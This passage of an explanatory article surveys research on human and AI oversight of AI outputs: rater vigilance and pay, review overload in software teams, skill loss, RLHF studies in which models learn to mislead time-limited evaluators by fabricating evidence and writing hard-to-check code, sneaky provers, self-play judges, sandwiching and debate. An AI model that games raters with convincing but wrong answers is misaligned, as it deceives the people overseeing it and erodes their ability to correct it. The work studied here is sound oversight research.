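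Attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have had modest success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in later experiments, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also raised false alarms, as a change of criterion would. For mammograms, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports more encouraging results for motivation, which a developer can influence through pay.

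### The price of keeping people attentive

When errors are rare, people also have less reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School built an economic model of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI makes fewer errors. A rational manager might therefore delay adopting a better system, let it run unchecked, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

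Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the model. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a person who makes effort e corrects its error with probability q(e). The final answer is then right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

If the AI fails with probability p, someone who makes no effort is still right with probability 1 − p, so paying for correct answers rewards effort only in the small share of cases where the AI fails.

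In a simple version, the payment needed to motivate the rater grows quickly as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose effort runs from 0 to 1, q(e) = e, and effort costs the rater e²/2 dollars. A rater who receives R dollars per correct answer then chooses e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, which costs the rater 12.5 cents, the developer must pay $5 per correct answer if the AI errs 10% of the time, $50 if it errs 1% of the time, and $500 if it errs 0.1% of the time.

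Yin and colleagues prove that pay proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate accuracy-based schemes, including random spot checks, can slow this growth but can't stop it. The cost stays finite if the developer plants AI errors in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for correcting them. In the simple version, a $10 bonus on 5% of tasks also produces an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of 25 cents per task, however reliable the AI is. This works only if raters can't tell the tasks with planted errors from ordinary ones.

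These models assume people care only about pay and effort. Professional pride might keep some raters attentive for less pay, although the Wharton summary casts doubt on whether norms are enough when AI rarely fails. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found experimentally that bonuses targeted at cases where human judgement should add most improved the joint results of people and AI, but increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

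### More decisions than anyone can check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that excess volume causes a collapse. Their example is software development in which AI agents write changes, automated tests run on them, and a person approves the result. While changes arrive more slowly than the reviewer can check them, the reviewer reads the code and approval reflects understanding. As changes arrive faster, the reviewer has less time for each one. Past some threshold, the reviewer has too little time to understand any change but must still give a verdict, and so falls back on a proxy, such as a report that all tests passed. More automated tests then make the problem worse, because they add signals that are quick to read without giving the reviewer more time.

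Romanchuk and Bondar call this "a phase transition in the decision regime, not a gradual loss of quality". They do not measure the threshold, and they implicitly assume that reviewers divide their time evenly. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to review 40 changes, and understanding a change takes at least 30 minutes. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each change understands none of them. A reviewer who reads 20 properly and approves the rest without review still checks half of them. With this second approach, detection falls gradually as the load grows.

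The best measurements look more like the second case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The number of pull requests eventually rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

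| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers do a fixed amount of careful review and their load doubles, the share of changes with a comment should fall from 39% to 19.5%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues found. Reviewers may still read a change carefully before approving it without comment, so these figures show how often reviewers commented, not the share of defects they caught.

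The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects that surface later. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for.

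Open-source projects show a similar dilution of review. In prominent AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on other changes. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. Among changes without detected AI use, the share that got a human review stayed near 80%, so tracking only that share would have missed the drop in comments.

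Scrutiny is thinner in the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), where 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more changes. Its interviews suggest that heavy volume may lead people to adopt AI review.

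Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the review load keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, as it does in Naito's model. The load is the number of items multiplied by the time each needs. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity once delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito presents this as theory with assumed growth rates.

### Skill that people stop practising

The effects described so far are reversible, since a rested rater with more time can catch errors again. Losing practice is slower to undo because it lowers the rater's competence. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the closest medical evidence, a study of doctors who search the bowel for growths called adenomas. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the rate at which doctors found adenomas in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study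 was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain some of the fall.

Gan and Gan's own contribution is a model of how an organisation might lose its ability to check work. Three sources of evidence add up to the rater's sensitivity: B, what people without special training can see; K, the skill that comes from training and practice; and G, the information from an automated checker. The probability of missing an error is

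P(miss) = Φ(a − d′), where d′² = B + K + G

The permitted false alarm rate sets the cut-off a, which is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. When the checker stops working, G drops to zero, and the organisation has to rely on B and K.

The model also gives the condition under which a better checker makes human skill less valuable:

d′² − a × d′ + 1 > 0

If the permitted false alarm rate is above about 2.3%, extra rater skill always adds less to detection as the checker improves. At a 5% rate, raising the rater's skill, K, from 0.48 to 2.46 lifts detection from 21.5% to 50% when there is no checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% when a very good one is running. An organisation that has such a checker and weighs training costs against errors caught will see little reason to pay for the extra skill.

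The condition can fail under a stricter limit on false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it fails when d′ is between 0.57 and 1.76, where raters catch only 4% to 28% of errors. In that range, each kind of evidence is rarely strong enough to reach the cut-off alone, so skill and automated checks reinforce each other. The condition concerns the value of skill while the checker works, so meeting it does not make it safe to let raters lose their skill.

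Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total cost, including the full harm from missed errors.

| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
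| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In these simulations, the organisation with the best checker suffers the sharpest collapse, even though none of the errors became harder. It recovers because it starts retraining at once, but errors that arrive in the meantime get through.

Other models give similar results. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn when they deal with AI failures and forget when they don't. To keep their skill, they must do a share γ/(φπ + γ) of their work with full engagement, where γ is the rate of forgetting, φ the rate of learning from failures, and π the AI's failure rate. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 50% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add that automating junior work removes the practice through which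 future experts learn to check.

Some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan cite American rules under which licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could require reviewers to do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take regular unaided tests. The minimum would depend on the share of errors reviewers must catch.

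## What happens to detection when models are trained for human approval?

A detection curve describes how often raters catch errors from one particular set. Training a model on those raters' approval changes which errors it makes, because training rewards the mistakes that raters miss and penalises the ones they catch. A curve measured before training may therefore overstate how well the same raters will do afterwards, even if fatigue or lost practice hasn't made them worse at finding errors.

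### Errors that get past the raters

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers. Half contain plain errors, which raters catch 90% of the time, and half contain hidden errors, which they catch 10% of the time. Raters also reject 10% of correct answers, so they do no better than chance on the hidden errors. They reject 90 answers with plain errors and 10 with hidden ones, a hit rate of 50%. If the developer keeps only the approved answers, 10 plain errors and 90 hidden ones remain. A new group of equally skilled raters would reject 9 of each, a hit rate of 18%.

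In general, removing whatever raters reject lowers the average hit rate from H to

H′ = H − Var(h) / (1 − H)

where Var(h) is the variance of the hit rate from one error to another. In the example the variance is 0.16, so H′ is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5, or 0.18. If all errors were equally easy to catch, the variance would be zero, and filtering would remove errors without making the rest harder to find.

Filtering still helps the developer, since it halves the number of errors. Training can also teach the model to present obvious errors in a form that raters miss, which is worse. The model then gives as many wrong answers as before, and raters catch fewer of them. To distinguish filtering from disguise, researchers have to check whether correctness rises along with approval.

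### Raters under time limits

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on a reading task and a programming task. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, small for the time.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At a normal reading speed, that is enough time to read about a fifth of the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it. They could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for the problem, 34 on average.

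The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, all native English speakers. The programming evaluators were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a training phase. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, for example $3 instead of $1.50 per reading question. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the model was trained for human approval.

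The researchers trained the models with three different rewards.

- The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, which an earlier study had collected.
- The general reading reward came from a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.
- The programming reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, and this rule matched real evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as evaluators matched each other (0.63).

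| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Rater error before and after | False acceptance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness in any set-up, so it did not work by filtering out errors. The false acceptance rates also cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, and its errors on those questions had become more convincing.

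A change in how readily raters approve outputs can't alone explain the results, because raters who had simply become readier to approve would have approved more correct outputs too. If the share of correct outputs stays fixed, approving more wrong outputs raises approval and error by the same amount, while rejecting more correct outputs raises error and lowers approval. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so almost the whole change came from raters approving more wrong programs. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, about 11 points of the rise in error came from approving more wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting more correct ones.

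The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model's training as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training.

The evaluators' comments help explain why. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more persuasive. On a question about open-access journals, the trained version made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained version sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted towards the other, which exposed its errors.

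The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the evaluator could easily find its mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its errors were harder to catch because it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

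Wen and colleagues also tried to detect such programs from the model's internal activations. In earlier work, a similar method had separated deliberately sabotaged code from normal code almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing.

### What the reward model could see

The reading results depend on an unusual feature of the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

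The model in training saw little more, because the code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

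Chandna and colleagues then corrected the general-reward set-up. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could take in the whole story, gave the story to the reward model as well, and had the model reason before it answered. They reported that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one feature of the set-up.

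Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in popular training software and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to simulate people who have no time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never explained this choice and presented the training as standard. A table in that paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model in training, which saw part of it, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

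Because of this dispute, the reading experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In effect, it simulated a reward from raters who are far beyond their competence and can judge only by style, and training on that reward made errors more convincing. The experiment is much weaker evidence about raters who catch some errors by checking, since a reward based on their judgements favours correct answers at least part of the time.

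Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluation, so the effect on detection in the corrected set-up is unknown. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong. It made fewer errors than the original model, but raters might have caught a smaller share of them, as in the filtering example.

The programming result looks sturdier. The critics found that the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not test how much this mattered, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the reward was the cause. When they trained the models on true correctness, correctness rose and false acceptance increased much less than with the imperfect rewards.

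### Is a 58.5% error rate inverted judgement?

Since raters can be wrong more than half the time and still have a positive d′, the answer depends on the share of wrong outputs, p:

error rate = p × false acceptance rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

The reading models were right about half the time, so p is about 0.5. With the task-specific reward, the 58.5% error rate and 65.1% false acceptance rate imply a false alarm rate of about 52%. For programming, the critics put the initial model's accuracy at about 35%, so p is about 0.65. The same calculation gives the following estimates.

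| Set-up | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41% → 65% | 55% → 48% | 0.4 → −0.4 |
| Reading, general reward | 47% → 70% | 65% → 74% | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| Programming | 30% → 48% | 66% → 58% | 0.9 → 0.3 |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones, which is inverted judgement. The proportion of wrong answers can't explain this, because the same figures would be consistent with a d′ of zero only if 78% of the model's answers were wrong, and a model that guesses between two options is wrong only half the time.

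The estimates are rough because they combine error rates for all outputs with false acceptance rates for a matched subset. The 58.5% error rate comes from 250 questions, so its margin of error is at least 6 points either way. The inversion appeared in only one of the three set-ups, where the reward model learned from judgements without seeing a passage. In the other two, raters ended up only slightly better than chance at detecting flaws.

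The evaluators were already weak at detecting errors before the model was trained for approval. A d′ of 0.4 or 0.5 on the reading task means that three minutes was hardly enough to check the answers, so the training moved evaluators from slightly above chance to around or below it. In programming, where they had a better way to check, the training reduced their sensitivity by about two thirds.

### Correct solutions that people cannot check

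Detection can also fall when the reward contains no human judgement. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

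Contractors judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. They could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions from the start of training, but they became slower and less accurate on solutions from later stages.

Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as how easily a reader can check a solution. To restore the lost legibility, they trained the model in repeated rounds against a much smaller one, the verifier.

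1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions whose final answers the researchers can check.
2. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, training rewards it for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, training rewards it for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
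3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and a fresh verifier starts the next round.

Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution (completeness) and reject every incorrect one that the prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues settle for approximate versions of both conditions. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its remaining errors became smaller and more localised.

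Contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the initial model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed.

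Training against a small AI verifier made solutions clearer to people, which Kirchner and colleagues admit is surprising. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers, where a program can already score the solutions. It will therefore help raters on other problems only if the model keeps writing checkable solutions there, which the study did not test.

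Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then stopped changing it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form while keeping its final answer. The solver alone got 57.0% of a set of grade-school problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A system trained with a version of the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%.

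The gap may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee note that their version of the ordinary game did not let the model reason before writing its proof, which could have lowered its score. They also did not test the solutions on human readers. Their evidence that the solutions became clearer is that they generally got shorter and better structured.

About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and raters would have a harder time spotting them if the translator made them look as tidy as the correct ones. Kim and Lee's reward discourages this by penalising the translator when it writes a convincing version of a wrong answer, but the penalty again depends on knowing the right answer during training.

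### AI judges that score an answer before finding their own

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment with an AI system as the judge, which is cheaper and allows many more conditions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play, where a single model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. (This is not the Zhou who led the 2024 study of five kinds of task.) Zhou also scored the answers against a key that the judge never saw. The results may not carry over to human judges.

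The model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Two rounds of self-play raised the share of answers that the judge approved from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's approval of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, while its approval of correct ones stayed at about 96%. As a result, d′, a signal detection measure of how well the judge distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.4 to 0.5.

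Judges built on other companies' models also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. A panel that approved an answer only when all three of its judges did still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the verdict of such a panel as the training reward, the panel's false acceptance rate rose too. Adding judges doesn't help much if they all favor the same features.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the given one if uncertain, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading. Like a human rater who solves the problem again, such a judge accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate.

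The remedy works only when the judge can solve the problem and the answer can be matched exactly. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, since most of its own solutions were wrong. The original effect does not always appear either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma instead, the judge's approval rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. With normal reasoning, the answer-writing model was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points after self-play. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so it stays small when the model makes few mistakes.

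Zhou also found that selection without any training was enough to exploit a judge's errors. The judge chose the best-looking program from several that a model had written for the same problem. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

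### A shift of the curve or a new shape

If training for approval only made errors harder to see, raters might start to fail at a lower level of difficulty while the detection curve kept its slope and floor. Filtering would change the curve differently. Suppose every error is either plain or hidden, raters catch 90% of plain errors and 10% of hidden ones, as before, and the share of hidden errors grows with difficulty.

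| Difficulty band | Plain errors | Hit rate at first | After one round of filtering | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The hit rate falls in a straight line as tasks get harder before training, but collapses after two rounds, although the raters have not changed. Filtering can lower the hit rate most where plain and hidden errors are mixed, and cannot lower it where all errors are alike. A team that measured a gradual decline before training could therefore face a steep one afterwards. Disguising errors would be worse, because it could turn plain errors into hidden ones even in the easiest band.

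No experiment has tested this prediction directly. Wen and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the tasks or the skill of the evaluators, so their results give two points in time and no curve. Kirchner and colleagues came closer by sorting problems into four groups based on how reliably the model solved them. The contractors' accuracy fell most on the problems the model could not reliably solve, but either a shifted curve or a steeper one would produce this pattern. The groups also reflect how hard the problems were for the model, which may differ from how hard they were for the contractors, and every problem was at grade-school level.

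The effect probably also depends on how raters check. In Zhou's experiments, training hardly affected the judge when it worked out its own answer first. If people behave similarly, training for approval should reduce detection only slightly on problems that raters solve themselves, and a lot on those they judge by appearance. Any existing drop in detection where raters switch between these methods would get deeper. Even a real check can fail, though. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the models were trained with a reward designed to imitate evaluators' testing, and their programs still passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

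The estimated d′ of −0.4 would put error detection below chance, a different pattern from either a gradual decline or a collapse to chance. Shifting a psychometric function along the difficulty axis can lower performance only to chance, so a negative d′ means that the function's minimum has fallen. The estimate comes from a single set-up whose reward could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers, so it is better evidence that approval training can push judgement below chance than that it usually does.

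## Does assistance move the point at which raters fail?

Developers can support struggling raters with tools, such as a chatbot they can question, a list of possible faults, or a pair of AI systems that argue opposite sides. These tools can make raters more accurate on work they could already check, but they postpone a collapse only if they extend the range of work raters can check.

For example, a reminder to look up every citation helps raters who already know how. A translation extends a rater's range to contracts in a language they can't read. The invented hit rates below apply both kinds of help to the earlier example of collapse.

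| Difficulty band | No help | Help within the range | Help that extends the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 89% |
| 3 | 86% | 95% | 88% |
| 4 | 22% | 22% | 86% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% | 22% |

In a psychometric function, help within the raters' range lowers the lapse rate (λ), while help that extends the range raises the threshold (α). A study that covered only bands 1 to 3 would make the wrong tool look better, because help within the range raises the average hit rate in those bands from 88% to 96%, while help that extends it raises the rate only to 89%.

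Accuracy can also rise when raters simply adopt a model's opinion, although raters who approve everything catch no errors.

### The first sandwiching experiment

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. They simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts.

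Both tasks, MMLU and QuALITY, used four-option questions. MMLU's were exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY's were about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five. On each task, four people answered 100 questions with help from a chat model that often made mistakes, and then another 100 without it.

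| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. However, the researchers had dropped one person from each group of five for scoring too high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They reasoned that these two already had the skills the model was supposed to supply, but acknowledged that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

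On QuALITY, participants found it useful to ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer, which they could check against the story by reading a paragraph instead of 5,000 words. This help extended what they could check in five minutes, but not necessarily what they could check without a time limit, since people then get about 94% right.

Help also made participants more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU, the group's vote reached maximum confidence on 84 questions and was right on 81% of them, so about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes were made with maximum confidence. The main results pool all the questions, so they do not show whether the model helped more on easy or hard ones.

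### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Confirmation bias is a simpler possible explanation for part of the gain on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. In the transcripts, they sent the model fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and they were most accurate when they did not consult it. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model but not on QuALITY, presumably because few people can answer questions about a story they have not had time to read.

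The transcripts alone can't show whether the questioning helped. People probably ask more about harder questions, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if it did help.

A rough calculation supports the explanation, though. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An accuracy of 57.2% without help implies that k is about 43%. If the participant stops guessing and copies a model that is right with probability m, accuracy becomes

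k + (1 − k) × m

With m also at 57.2%, the calculation gives 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on questions people don't know as on those they do. For QuALITY it gives 72%, and participants scored 77%, which leaves more room for a benefit from checking quotations.

This strategy doesn't extend the range of questions on which participants can catch errors, since they correct the model only on questions they could have answered alone. Their gain over the model is k × (1 − m), or about 18 percentage points here. If the model improved to 95% accuracy, the gain would fall to about 2 points, and if it correctly answered every question the participants could answer alone, there would be no gain.

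### Checking the model's answer with research

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers, which the researchers call a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it, a significant difference, and 73% for people who also read the arguments.

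The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer by GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

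Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Experts looked at the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research would probably help a non-expert find the right answer.

On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the research made participants more confident in its answer on average. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief.

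A search that finds no contradiction is a good reason to trust a particular answer more. If research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, finding none should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 1.36 (0.95/0.70), and finding one should divide them by 6. But across all the wrong answers, the average logarithm of the odds should fall by about 0.3, because the occasional contradiction lowers it so much. An ideal reasoner's average confidence in wrong answers, measured this way, can never be expected to rise with more evidence. The participants' average confidence did rise, so they must have overrated supportive findings, underrated contradictions, or both.

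The researchers compare results on questions that GPT-4 got right with results on those it got wrong, but do not break them down by difficulty. They also caution that stronger methods or expert judges might do better.

### Pointing to a possible fault

A written critique changes the rater's job from finding an error to confirming one. Nie and colleagues found that confirming errors was easier than finding them for an AI judge of proofs. If this is also true for people, critiques should help raters detect errors in harder work. Prover-verifier games instead make the work itself easier to check.

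Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise two early studies in *FindTheFlaws*. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts when they also saw critiques written by a model. McAleese and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs, which gave them examples for training models to write critiques.

We can't tell from a 50% increase in flaws found whether people found more of the subtle flaws or just more of the obvious ones. The gain would also be worth less if people rejected more good summaries. Suppose a rater who catches 30% of flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers gets help from a critic. The critic identifies the real flaw in 70% of flawed answers and raises a false objection to 50% of correct ones.

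| Rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
| With critic, accepts 80% of real objections and 20% of spurious ones | 69% | 19% | 1.4 |
| With critic, accepts every objection | 79% | 55% | 0.7 |

The rater who accepts every objection has the highest hit rate but slightly lower sensitivity than with no critic. A critic therefore extends the range over which raters can detect errors only as far as they can judge its objections, and only to flaws it finds. If the same model writes both the answer and the critique, it may overlook its own mistakes.

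### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

According to Recchia and colleagues, several experiments found that judges, including human ones, were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly chosen side. That is a weak baseline, because a judge who trusts such an adviser will be right only half the time. Real systems usually give their best answer, and *Confirmation bias* reports no known public test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model's own answer. Its one-turn debates did not do so either.

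In many of these experiments, the debaters could also read a text that the judge could not, so the judges lacked information rather than skill. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a gap in ability instead, using only AI judges. Two stronger models answered difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The researchers kept the questions on which the models disagreed and one was right, and a weaker judge then chose an answer.

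Their preferred alternative to debate is disagreement resolution, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and can change their positions. The table averages results across two pairs of advisers and two weak judges.

| Judge's accuracy | GPQA | SuperGPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24% | 17% | 17% |
| Five-turn debate | 57% | 52% | 38% |
| Two advisers who do not interact | 56% | 59% | 55% |
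| Disagreement resolution | 71% | 66% | 49% |
| Always trusting the stronger adviser | 63% | 69% | 62% |

Debate raised the judges' overall accuracy from 20% to 49%, but picking one of the two advisers at random would have scored 50%, since one of them was always right. The judges seem to have gained a shortlist of two answers but no ability to choose between them. On HLE they did worse than random picking, which would mean that wrong arguments persuaded them more often than right ones, unless they often picked some third answer.

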